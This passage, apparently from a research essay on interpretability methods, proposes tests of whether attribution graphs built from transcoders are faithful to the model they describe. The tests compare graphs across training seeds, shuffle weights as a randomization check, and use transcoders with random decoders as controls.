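For an attribution graph, one would train several transcoders that differ only in their seeds, build a graph with each for the same prompt, and match features that are active on the same text. One graph could harmlessly have a single "Texas" node where another had two, but it would be a failure if only one of them had any step for the state, or if they implied different results for the same intervention, because both graphs describe the same model. Comparing the graphs would be easier with a target that doesn't depend on the dictionary,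 such as the direction of a linear probe for Texas. Researchers could then check whether the same tokens contribute to it in every graph.

One obstacle is that this test needs several cross-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues describe training one as a significant up-front expense. Starting with per-layer transcoders for a small open model would be more practical.

### Checking the steps in between

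Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that graphs are easier to test than saliency maps. A saliency map shows only which pixels supposedly mattered. Researchers can also use a graph to predict how intermediate steps will respond to an intervention, then check the prediction in the original model, as they did for the Dallas prompt. An explanation that did not depend on the trained weights would probably yield few correct predictions of this kind.

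A result from Ameisen and colleagues supports this reply. When they ablated features, influence predicted the effect on the output better than the features' activations did. Activations alone contain no information about the weights that connect a feature to the output, so this comparison resembles a randomization test, and the graph passed it. A stricter test would shuffle the weights among features with similar activations and recompute influence. The gap in predictive accuracy between the real and shuffled graphs would show how much of that accuracy comes from the connections.

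Successful interventions also need random controls. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries worked as well as trained ones for targeted edits, and models with random weights can pass swap tests when the search is flexible enough. Controlling a model through a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is one of the model's own units. To test this for graphs, researchers could train a transcoder with random, fixed decoder vectors and repeat the perturbation experiments with it. If its graphs predicted the effects equally well, the accuracy of ordinary graphs would be no reason to prefer their particular features.
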